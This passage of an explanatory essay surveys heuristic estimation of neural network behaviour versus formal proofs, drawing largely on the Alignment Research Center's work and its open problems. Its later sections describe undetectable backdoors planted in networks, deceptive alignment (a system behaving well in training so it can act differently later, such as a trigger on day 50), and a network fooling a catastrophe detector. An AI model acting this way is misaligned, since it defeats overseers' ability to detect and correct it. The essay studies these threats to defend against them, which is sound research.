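The autoencoder's errors, the part of each activation it fails to reproduce, are another kind of leftover. They can be tested much as Gross and colleagues tested the attention table, by replacing each real error with a random one of the same length. Real errors changed a language model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random ones did, which suggested that they contained important structure. Later in 2024, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the comparison on GPT-2 using random changes with the same correlations as real activations.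 Against this baseline, the errors no longer had an unusually large effect. The earlier baseline had given a poor estimate by treating every direction as equally likely, and much of the mistake came from ignoring measurable correlations.

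## How well do estimates that assume independence work?

An estimate can account for the dependencies in a network that take little compute to calculate, and assume there are no others. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues described one such method, called cumulant propagation. It estimates the distribution of each layer's activations from the previous layer's distribution, without running the network on any input.

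### Following a distribution through a network

A very small network is enough to show how this works. Its only input, x, comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer has two units:

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

The last unit adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero:

z = h₁ + h₂ − 1, output = max(0, z)

Since h₁ + h₂ is just the size of x, we can calculate the average output exactly, and it is 0.167. An estimator that doesn't notice this can proceed as follows:

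1. Calculate the average and variance of each first-layer unit. Because x is normal, these are exactly 0.399 and 0.341.
2. Calculate the average of z, which is 0.399 + 0.399 − 1 = −0.202. Averages add up in this way whether or not the units are related.
3. Calculate the variance of z.
4. Treat z as normal. If its mean is μ and its standard deviation σ, the average of max(0, z) is σφ(μ/σ) + μΦ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it.

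Mean propagation assumes in step 3 that the two units are independent. Their variances then add up to 0.682, and the estimate is 0.238, which is 43% too high.

Covariance propagation also tracks the covariance between each pair of units. Here h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, so the average of their product is 0, while the product of their averages is 0.159. Their covariance is therefore −0.159. The variance of z includes this covariance twice, so it falls to 0.363, and the estimate becomes 0.153.

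The remaining error comes from treating z as normal, when it never goes below −1 and has a long right tail. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant measures how lopsided one variable is, or a relation among several that covariances miss. For a normal distribution, all cumulants above second order are zero. Cumulant propagation keeps the cumulants up to some chosen order. In the example, the third cumulant of z, κ₃, is 0.218, which adds a correction of −κ₃μφ(μ/σ)/(6σ³), or about 0.013.

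| Method | What it keeps | What it presumes to be zero | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean propagation | Averages and variances | Covariances and all higher cumulants | 0.238 |
| Covariance propagation | Covariances as well | Third-order cumulants and above | 0.153 |
| Third-order cumulant propagation | Third-order cumulants as well | Fourth-order cumulants and above | 0.165 |
| Exact calculation | Everything | Nothing | 0.167 |

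A more detailed estimate can be less accurate. Adding only the usual fourth-cumulant correction would lower the estimate to 0.158, further from the true value.

Any two different products of 13 coin tosses are independent, so every covariance is zero and covariance propagation would miss the dependence among the products. Third-order cumulants can detect it, because two tosses determine their product and the third-order cumulant of those three variables is 1.

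Including higher-order cumulants takes more computation. A layer of 1,024 units has about half a million pairs and 179 million triples, and each further order multiplies the number of cumulants by several hundred.

### How good is good enough?

Random sampling is the obvious baseline, since it works on any network and requires no understanding of it. Averaging a network's outputs on N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made sampling its standard in the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every network design has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling in about the same time, provided that the estimator is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be at most about as long as the list of weights.

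Write M(c, x) for the network's output, where x is the random part of the input and c, the context, is the rest. Let ε² be 1/N. The conjecture requires that

average over c of [G(c) − average over x of M(c, x)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of [variance over x of M(c, x)]

and that G takes no longer than a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network. The context is there to close a loophole. Without it, the explanation could simply state the answer. With it, the explanation has to be ready before anyone picks the context, and there are usually too many contexts to list an answer for each.

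G must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but it means that G deduces its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples. Suppose the structure identified so far suggests an average output of 0, and G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2ⁿ. It can use the 100 outputs it computed, but it must keep its estimate of 0 for the remaining inputs, because nothing deduced from the structure implies that they behave like those 100.

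The boundary between mechanistic and non-mechanistic methods isn't sharp. For some activation functions, ARC's own method approximates an integral by evaluating the integrand at 100 fixed points. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* says this is arguably not mechanistic.

An estimator that only matched sampling would be of little use for rare failures. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even on networks with no structure will do much better on networks with a lot of structure. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10^−18. Estimating the catastrophe's probability directly would take about 10^18 samples.

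The principle is only that a good explanation exists. A second version is that an algorithm can also build one while the network trains, in time proportional to the training time. If building the explanation took as long as training, the total computation would double. ARC considers that increase small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

### Random half-spaces and random puzzles

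ARC began with problems where everything is random, so there is no special structure to explain. One task is to take k random directions in n dimensions and estimate the chance that another random vector is within 90 degrees of all of them. Each direction rules out half of the space, so if the conditions were independent, the chance would be 1/2^k. But the directions overlap slightly, and a good estimate has to account for this.

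ARC's method adds the conditions one at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates the function "x has met every condition so far". After multiplying in the next condition, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of low degree. This assumes the discarded high-degree part won't matter for later conditions. With more computation, the method can keep polynomials of higher degree.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends this approach to counting the solutions of random 3-SAT puzzles. ARC reports that the methods match or beat sampling on both problems, apart from logarithmic factors. They fall further behind sampling on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, which is the number of ways to pick a 1 from every row without using any column twice. ARC shared the details as working notes, not a finished paper.

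The 3-SAT case shows how much easier an estimate can be than a proof. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. If we treat the clauses as independent, a puzzle with 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses should have 2^1,000 × (7/8)^10,000 solutions, or about 10^−279, so it almost certainly has none. Yet nobody knows how to find a short proof that a typical puzzle of this kind has no solution.

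### Random networks

ARC's best results are for networks with random weights. The 2026 paper on wide random networks proves that a form of cumulant propagation is faster than sampling when the layers are wide enough. With n units per layer, the time needed to reach a squared error of about ε² grows with n²/ε² for sampling, but only with n/ε² for cumulant propagation.

The theorem requires that the number of layers stay fixed while the width grows, that ε² shrink at least as fast as 1/n², and that the activation functions be polynomials, which excludes the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It also concerns the estimator's average error over random choices of the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate for any particular network.

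ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) tests these methods on networks of the usual kind, whose units replace negative sums with zero. The true averages came from running each network on 17 billion random inputs. In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, they had a tenth to a hundredth of sampling's error. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. The methods also did badly on narrow networks, where keeping more cumulants sometimes increased the error. When compared by running time, they often did worse than sampling, which the paper attributes to unoptimized code.

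Even in a completely random network, the method has to approximate a unit's variance more accurately than the covariance between different units. Two different units in a wide random layer usually have a covariance of about 1/√n, so an approximation that keeps only the first term of a series is accurate. But a unit's variance doesn't shrink as the layer widens. Using the first-term approximation for both stopped the error from falling with width, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

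The methods were also tested on rare events, by estimating how often a unit's value exceeded 3. The third-order method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. That many samples are too few to measure a probability much below 1 in 5,695, and for such events guessing zero gives a smaller error than sampling. The third-order method was typically off by less than 30% for events as rare as 1 in 570,000. It beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

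A simpler alternative assumed the final values were normally distributed and did worse, mainly because it left out the third and higher cumulants. Terms that barely affect an average can greatly affect the tail of a distribution.

### Deep networks

The error of cumulant propagation grows with depth, unlike the error of sampling. The researchers conjecture that, for a network with L hidden layers of n units each, the squared error of cumulant propagation, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where K is the highest cumulant order kept.

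In 2026, ARC set up a public contest to find better methods for estimating the average outputs of random networks within a fixed computing budget. Contestants could use sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), by a participant, collects the published results. Estimates based only on averages and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling, and a larger computing budget did not help. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold with 4 layers to 1.3-fold with 32. One team traced this decline to errors in the averages, which accumulate because each layer passes them on without shrinking them.

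Another team found that errors from different layers partly cancel, so correcting only one layer often made the final estimate worse. Multiplying by a constant of about 0.992 cut the squared error to about a third of its previous value, though nobody has derived that constant from theory. The census covers only published methods, so it omits those of the leading contestants, who had published nothing.

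Several teams made these estimates more useful by combining them with sampling. One team ran random inputs through the network and compared the sampled averages at the sixth layer with the calculated ones. The difference measured how unrepresentative the sample was, and using it to correct the final result reduced the squared error by a factor of 2.4.

For the second phase, the organizers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant methods more competitive. By the conjectured formula, this should reduce the error of a third-order method by a factor of 8³, or about 500. In September, the contestant 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* (2026) that a third-order method with an approximate fourth-order term, coded by Anthropic's Claude, scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. Setting the third cumulant to zero in just the last layer made the squared error ten times larger.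 So the same approach can do much worse or much better than sampling depending on the network's shape, even when all the weights are random.

### Trained networks

Training can make high-order relations important, and keeping only the low-order ones is then no longer justified. ARC gives this as the reason its method doesn't yet work for trained networks. It proposes giving the estimator an explanation that specifies which high-order relations to track, and updating that explanation at each step of training.

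ARC first tried to explain a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. The explanation consists of tables of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these tables during training. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from them. It can do this by brute force if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, but in 2025 ARC had no efficient method for more moderate widths.

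| Problem | What ARC has proved or sketched | What it has tested | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half-spaces | A method that matches sampling up to logarithmic factors, in working notes | ARC says it competes with sampling in practice | Half-spaces chosen by training |
| Random networks | A proof for polynomial activation functions, fixed depth and large width | Several common activation functions, with up to 12 hidden layers | Very deep networks and narrow ones |
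| Two layers, the second trained | A partial sketch | No tests reported | Adding up the series efficiently |

The researchers also used covariance propagation to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. Training reduced an estimate of the average difference between their outputs, instead of the difference on sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the estimates are accurate only for random networks, and the small network stops being random as it learns. Another is that sampling errors differ from step to step and tend to average out, whereas the estimator's errors can persist.

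The paper on wide random networks notes that in 2022 Fischer and colleagues used covariance propagation to train small networks on more practical tasks, including recognizing handwritten digits. This shows that such estimates can guide training, but not that they would be accurate for a network trained in the usual way.

### The largest-of-four transformer again

In 2024 Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. The Alignment Research Center says the explanation roughly follows the cubic proof, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. As a result, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. The Center's essay doesn't give the estimates. The average true accuracy is 99.92%, while the cubic proof guarantees 95.3% and the basic sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2%.

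It is easy to estimate this network's accuracy more closely than the proofs do. Someone who knew only that the network had trained well could guess 100% and be off by just 0.08 percentage points. A harder test is whether the explanation correctly predicts the 0.08% failure rate, or which sequences the network gets wrong. Replacing the leftover attention noise with random numbers gave a figure about 30% too low, which suggests that independence is a fair approximation for at least one of the error terms.

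### Rare outputs of language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested estimates on trained language models in *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025). They used small transformers with one to four layers and drew the inputs from precisely defined distributions. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular unlikely token as its next word. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model, so the token would usually not appear even once in plain sampling.

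One of the two approaches compared, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to its final activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce a given token. One version splits each activation vector into two parts and assumes that the parts are independent. It can then pair the first part from any run with the second part from any run, so N runs give N² combinations.

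Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely and runs the model on those more often. It then gives those results less weight to compensate. If a certain kind of input is a thousand times more common in the altered distribution than in the original, each success on such an input counts as a thousandth of a success.

On trained language models, both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, which assumed independence. Unlike extrapolation, though, importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, so it can fail when these are hard to find.

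Hilton says in the talk *Low probability estimation* that the team then moved to simpler models, including networks with random weights. ARC's results for rare events are therefore much stronger for random networks than for trained ones.

### Scoring explanations in bits

A poor explanation can still give a close estimate, as with the guess of 100%. The Alignment Research Center's surprise accounting scores the explanation itself. For the logic circuit that always outputs "true", noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces the total surprise from 256 bits to about 107.

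That gate joins two halves of the same shape, and getting from 107 bits to 23 takes two more steps:

1. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern. Where the inputs enter, a NOT in one half always faces a plain connection in the other, and further in they always match. Stating this takes 15 bits, one for each pair of connections. It implies that the two halves tend to disagree slightly, with a correlation of −0.125. The chance of "true" rises from 75% to 78%, and the total barely changes, from 107.25 bits to 107.17.
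2. Every AND gate in one half faces an OR gate in the other, and vice versa. Stating this takes 7 more bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it makes one half the exact negation of the other, which brings the total down to 23 bits.

The final explanation is also a proof, while the earlier ones are estimates that assume the remaining gates are random. The same reasoning turns an estimate into a proof once someone has found all the relevant structure. But the first step saved almost nothing by itself, so an algorithm that kept only observations with an immediate benefit might discard the pattern of NOT gates and never reach the proof.

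ARC suggests judging whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Here the designer chose one half at random and then copied its negation, so barring a coincidence there is nothing more to explain. For a trained network, the selection happens during training. ARC therefore proposes adjusting the explanation alongside the weights, using gradient descent to keep the total number of bits as low as possible.

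## What can go wrong when an estimate replaces a proof?

A correct proof may establish less than one would like, but no later discovery can overturn it. The cubic proof guarantees that the largest-of-four transformers get at least 95.3% of sequences right on average, so later findings about those networks can only show that this figure is too low. An estimate can be too high or too low, and overlooking a single relation can make it wrong by many orders of magnitude.

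Suppose a network causes harm only when two rare things, A and B, happen on the same input, and each happens on one input in a million. Someone who knows of no relation between them multiplies the two probabilities and estimates that harm occurs on one input in 10^12. At a billion requests a day, that is about once in three years. But if A and B have a common cause and always happen together, the true rate is one in a million, or 1,000 times a day. A proof that used only the two separate rates could show only that harm is no more common than A, so its bound would be one in a million, which is the true rate here.

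Ten million random tests would reveal a relation this strong, because A would turn up about ten times, always with B. Weaker relations are harder to find. If B accompanies A only once in a thousand times, the estimate is still a thousand times too low, but it would take about a billion tests to see A and B together once.

### A certainty that was wrong

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the estimated probability of a statement fell from 1 to 0. The question is whether a³ + b³ = c³ has any solutions in positive whole numbers. Let a be the larger of the two numbers on the left:

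1. The sum a³ + b³ lies between a³ and 2a³, a range of a³ numbers. It can take a different values, one for each b.
2. The same range contains about 0.26a cubes.
3. If the two sets are unrelated, the expected number of matches is a × 0.26a / a³, or 0.26/a.
4. Added up over all a, these small numbers grow without limit, so there should be infinitely many solutions.

The estimate predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, but the estimate gives that outcome a probability of about 5%, so the search is only mild evidence of a mistake. A formula that turns any solution into a larger one overturns the estimate. More careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so the lack of small solutions means there are none at all.

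In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. The same kind of estimate predicts infinitely many exceptions, spread very thinly, and this time it was right. The smallest, found by a computer search in 1988, is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. Someone who had checked both this equation and the one for cubes up to 100,000 would have found no solutions, and could not have told from the estimates which estimate to trust. Christiano and colleagues consider reversals like the one for cubes unusual.

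### Choosing which facts to mention

Whoever chooses the arguments for an estimate can bias it, whereas a valid proof holds no matter who wrote it or why. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no visible pattern. The default estimate is 0, and the true total is typically about 100 in size. Here, an argument is a calculation of one term. Someone who presents only +1 terms can raise the estimate to about 5,000 without saying anything false, because they leave out the −1 terms that would roughly cancel the +1 terms. An opponent who presents only −1 terms can lower it to about −5,000.

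Christiano and colleagues show that letting two sides debate can fail to fix this when one side has more efficient arguments. Suppose a third of the terms in a sum are +2 and the rest are −1, so that they average zero. If each side reveals 1,000 terms that favor it, the estimate is +1,000, because each +2 moves the estimate twice as far as each −1. For some infinite sums of this kind, the estimate grows forever although the true total is finite. Proving limits on the quantity doesn't solve the problem either. They construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but well-chosen arguments can repeatedly swing the estimate from near one limit to near the other.

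They answer that an estimate is a reasonable belief only if nobody selected the arguments to mislead. Otherwise one also has to reason about how the arguments were chosen, which their kind of estimator can't do. They think estimates fail to settle down only for badly behaved quantities, and say that if this happened for all quantities, the whole project would be in doubt.

For a network, an algorithm would choose the arguments. If it looks for an explanation of why the network performs well, it also favors arguments that support that conclusion. Surprise accounting limits this somewhat, because it penalizes an explanation for every fact it includes.

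### Conditions on an estimator

The six properties that Christiano and colleagues want from an estimator are mostly rules of consistency:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- Given a proof that a quantity is not negative, the estimate is not negative.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
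- Where no argument relates two quantities, the estimator follows the presumption of independence.

Cumulant propagation breaks the third rule. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, as is that of Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. Then

average of (X − 2Y + Z)² = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2 × covariance of X and Z

If we assume the missing covariance is zero, the estimate is −1.2, but a square can't be negative. A better guess for the covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since X and Z are both closely related to Y, and this makes the estimate 0.42. Replacing negative estimates with zero would throw away information and could break the rule about sums. When the missing information is about relations among many variables at once, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

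ARC later considered a further condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Take the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120, and add them up. With no calculation, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The digit for 101 turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the digit for 102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. An estimator that could foresee the direction of the next change should already have made it. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given the arguments Π, and Π′ is some of those arguments, the condition is

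G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

This requirement copies the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, but an estimator could satisfy it by recognizing nested expressions and treating them as a special case. ARC therefore tried requiring that an estimator's errors average out over a whole collection of problems and be uncorrelated with the known clues. Linear regression is the natural way to achieve this, but even for a simple class of problems, finding the exact regression weights is as hard as solving 3-SAT. For another class, regression gave negative estimates of quantities that are obviously positive. ARC rejected this version of the requirement and left open what the right version would be.

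Neither version would prevent cherry-picking. The estimator for the square roots satisfies the equation above, but someone can still raise its estimate by revealing only the high digits.

### Relations that someone has hidden

Someone can also plant an unnoticed relation deliberately. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it change a network's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to judge loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor, then charge applicants to learn which tiny change to the requested amount guarantees approval.

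One of their methods adds a check for a digital signature to any network. People who can only run the network will never find an input on which the backdoor makes a difference, but those who can read the weights might notice the check. A second method withstands inspection of all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed:

1. Each first-layer unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a random direction and b is a random number. Training only decides how much weight each unit gets.
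2. The attacker picks a secret vector s and draws directions that look random, except that g·s is always close to a whole number plus a half.
3. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. This reverses the sign of every unit, and so reverses the network's answer.

If we estimated as though the directions were unrelated, we would conclude that no single vector does this. To correct the estimate, we would have to notice the relation, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell the doctored directions from undoctored ones, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The network's ordinary accuracy is unaffected, so an estimate of its average performance would still be right, but it would fail for inputs chosen by someone who knows the secret.

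Requiring a proof doesn't solve this problem, but it fails more safely. If an efficient program could certify that honest networks are free of such a vector, it could also distinguish them from doctored ones, so no such program exists under the same assumption. Bandeira and colleagues used this argument for random matrices. An efficient prover would therefore certify neither kind of network, whereas an estimator would report with high confidence that both are safe.

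These results cover limited kinds of network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the second method applies only to networks that have a single layer of units and whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to any training method followed by a scrambling step, but the necessary scrambling is still far from practical.

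*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to plant a backdoor in a deep network without scrambling. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n whole numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The trainer hides a vector z that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output, so two very different inputs produce nearly the same result. Even someone with unlimited computation can barely tell the backdoored weights from weights without a backdoor, and the detectable difference is roughly proportional to √(m/n). Finding such a pair of inputs without knowing z is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

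This second result is less of a problem for the presumption of independence. If doctored and honest weights are almost indistinguishable even with unlimited computation, honest weights must nearly always contain such vectors too. With n = 1,000 and m = 10, there are about 10^477 vectors made of −1, 0 and 1, and only ten sums have to be close to zero, so some vectors will meet the condition by chance. An estimate based on independence would correctly predict that these vectors exist, but not which ones they are. In Goldwasser's network, by contrast, the relation itself is abnormal. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that the backdoor in that network gives its owner little advantage, because others can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better.

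### Watching the network as it trains

ARC worries less about dishonest companies than about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats this as a backdoor that training itself planted. One response is to check each input as it arrives instead of looking for the backdoor in advance.

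ARC studied this as a game. An attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and produces a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first on nearly all other inputs. A defender sees either the first function with a random input or the second with the trigger, and has to say which. A defender with unlimited computation can win if the two functions disagree rarely enough. The defender trains several new models on the given function's answers and flags the input if their majority vote differs from that function's answer. However, ARC doubts that this would work against deceptive alignment, where the trigger would not be random and the new models might also be deceptive. ARC also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that with realistic limits on computation the attacker can leave the defender doing hardly better than guessing.

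ARC replies that the attacker in this proof relies on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily spot the backdoor. The people who train a network can observe the whole process, so nothing has to be hidden from them. This is one reason ARC wants to build the explanation alongside the network.

The record of training would have to be very complete, though. In the attack by Goldwasser and colleagues, the company follows the training procedure on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers used to start it. A record that left out how those numbers were chosen would show nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together. This could work if the company only provides computing power for a standard procedure, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished network.

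Mark Xu of ARC gave Filan an example, involving no cryptography, of what an explanation might catch. Suppose a system checks each day whether day 50 has arrived and turns harmful if it has, but training stops at day 40. An explanation of its good behavior in training has to include the fact that the check always gave the same answer. On day 50 the answer changes, and an alarm can go off before anyone knows what the system is about to do. Xu acknowledged that the same alarm would also go off the first time the system saw a new year in the date. For inputs like those in training, he expected the rate of false alarms to be about one over the number of training examples. There is no such limit in unfamiliar situations, where a warning matters most.

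### Do proofs and estimates belong in one system?

A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC came to think that the project rested on a confusion. On this view, logic and statistics are separate subjects, and arguments like the one about twin primes just happen to involve both. Chemists and information theorists both study DNA, but that doesn't mean a theory unites their fields.

The critic later withdrew the blanket objection after seeing how ARC's no-coincidence conjecture calls for both kinds of reasoning. Suppose a circuit outputs 0 on every input anyone tries. It might output 1 only when it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, in which case fully explaining its behavior requires a proof of that hypothesis. Or it might output 1 only when 100 scrambled bits are all zero, in which case the explanation is that this has a probability of just 2^−100. A general account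 of surprising behavior in circuits would need to handle both cases, as well as circuits that combine them.

A narrower objection is that there is no single correct way to presume independence. The claim that certain bits are unrelated if part of a circuit is random is itself a mathematical statement, which someone has to prove for each design. The critic also expects that no system for presuming independence will uncover what cryptography hides, and would rather see ARC study particular kinds of network than search for a universal language of arguments. ARC's recent work on random networks mostly takes that approach, but it leaves open whether one system can do both jobs.

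### Is finding an explanation too much to ask?

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 thought its full plan had almost no chance of success, whereas colleagues there usually put the chance at 10–20%. One difficulty is deciding what needs explaining. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words occur together in its training data, and the network contains no deeper reason. But if an explanation can assume such regularities, it might also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, and that assumption could hide deception. An algorithm that tried to explain everything could instead waste its compute. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not why, and the algorithm could use up its compute rediscovering gravity.

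The Alignment Research Center had earlier argued that finding an explanation should take no more computation than training the model. If each training step changes the model only slightly, a slight change to the explanation may be enough to account for it. The Center also considered a possible counterexample, the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to state, but explaining a regularity in the grid may require describing a much larger pattern of cells. The Center answered that a pattern must appear often to matter, so a search that takes no more computation than running the program should find it. At the time, it had neither a strong argument for the general claim nor a clear counterexample.

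In 2026 an ARC researcher replied to the former colleague that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything when a network and its surroundings consist entirely of computation. For a chess program, this would include estimating how much losing a queen lowers its chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing a set of test games. The estimator can handle unstructured details by computing for longer, so the explanation no longer has to include them. Only facts about outside data may go unexplained, and the simpler those facts are, the better. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

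This reply makes the plan easier to test, but ARC has not yet shown that the plan works for trained networks, even in purely computational settings. ARC has put off most of the work on outside data until it does.

The former researcher also objected that very small probabilities may be smaller than the estimate's error. If a catastrophe happens on one input in a billion and the estimate is typically off by one in a million, the result will look much the same whether or not the danger exists. Another ARC researcher counted this among the most serious objections. A useful estimate must have an error smaller than the probability, and ARC's methods have achieved that only for moderately rare events, mostly in random networks.

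Even an accurate estimate might measure the wrong thing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would estimate how often a second program, a catastrophe detector, flags the network's output. ARC acknowledges that a network smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. ARC could then correctly estimate that an alarm is very unlikely even though a catastrophe is not.

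## Can networks be built or trained to have short proofs?

Ordinary training does nothing to make a network easy to prove things about, but a developer could change the network to make proofs easier. Gross told Filan in 2025 that he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, provided that developers of high-stakes systems are willing to change their models. He expected this to take a lot of difficult work. He plans to suppress noise that serves no function, then replace arrangements that happen to work on average with systematic ones that a checker can confirm.

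### Suppressing useless noise

Training the network further, with a penalty on whatever the explanation leaves out, could suppress the noise. For the largest-of-four transformer, the best linear-time bound on attention noise is 97, which comes from multiplying four leftover matrices with their signs ignored. The bound shrinks in proportion to each matrix, so reducing the leftovers in the query and key matrices to a quarter of their size would divide it by 16, to about 6. That is less than the step in attention from one token to the next, and the network should work about as well as before.

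Gross's 2024 slides for the Topos Institute list fine-tuning, heuristic arguments and sampling as remedies for noise. In 2025 he was advising projects that tried fine-tuning, but they don't seem to have published results as of December 2026.

Published work has instead trained the explanation to fit the network. The penalty in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* changes the crosscoder, not the language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 against a verifier's bound on its error. In the layer they tested, this lowered the proved error by about 90% for inputs close to a given sentence. But when synonyms replaced words in the sentence, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest. Ladner and Althoff mostly blame GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted next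 word for 21% of the paraphrases that replace a single word. A better explanation can't make the network provably stable if the network itself is this fragile.

### Cancellation by design

Other small terms, such as the slight overlaps between feature directions, can't be shrunk because another part of the network depends on them. Gross would choose these directions by a rule, as in the Kerdock code, so that nobody has to compare every pair. A simpler family of directions shows why a rule can be enough.

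Take the prime number 509 and give each feature its own pair of whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 508. The feature's direction has 1,018 coordinates, which form 509 points on a circle. Point number x lies at the angle 2π(ax² + bx)/509. This gives 259,081 directions. For any two of them, let A and B be the differences between their values of a and b. After scaling every direction to length 1, their overlap is

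(1/509) × sum over x of cos(2π(Ax² + Bx)/509)

Each cosine is the horizontal part of an arrow of length 1, so it is enough to find the length of the arrows' sum:

1. If A is zero, the arrows are evenly spaced around the circle and cancel exactly.
2. Otherwise, square the length of the sum. The result adds up, for every x and every h from 0 to 508, the cosine of the angle between arrow x and arrow x + h (counting past 508 starts again at 0).
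3. That angle is 2π(2Ahx + Ah² + Bh)/509. For any h except 0, the angles are evenly spaced as x varies, so their cosines add up to zero.
4. Only the 509 terms with h = 0 remain, and each equals 1. The sum's length is therefore √509, or 22.6, and the overlap is at most 22.6/509, or 0.044.

This is square-root cancellation again, but here the products of different terms cancel by arithmetic instead of by chance. For 50,000 features, a checker only has to compare about 51 million coordinates with the formula, whereas checking every pair of random directions took 1.3 trillion multiplications.

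Even with this rule, the total interference from 99 other active features could reach 4.4 by this bound, compared with a signal of 1. Checking every pair of random directions gave a bound of about 20. A theorem by Lloyd Welch implies that any 50,000 directions in 1,024 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.031, so no rule could bring this kind of bound below about 3. To guarantee that interference stays below the signal, the network would also have to keep fewer features active at once, about 23 with this family. Nobody has shown that a language model can learn to use such directions without losing performance.

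### Training against a verifier's bound

Certified training already produces networks with some properties that verifiers can prove. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each example, while adversarial training lowers it on the worst nearby input that an attack can find. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole region around the example. The bound usually comes from interval bound propagation, which ignores the signs of the weights when it computes the width of the intervals after each linear layer.

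This discourages the network from relying on cancellation. When two units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the interval for their sum is twice as wide as the true range. If training changes both units to compute x₁, their sum stays the same and the interval is exact.

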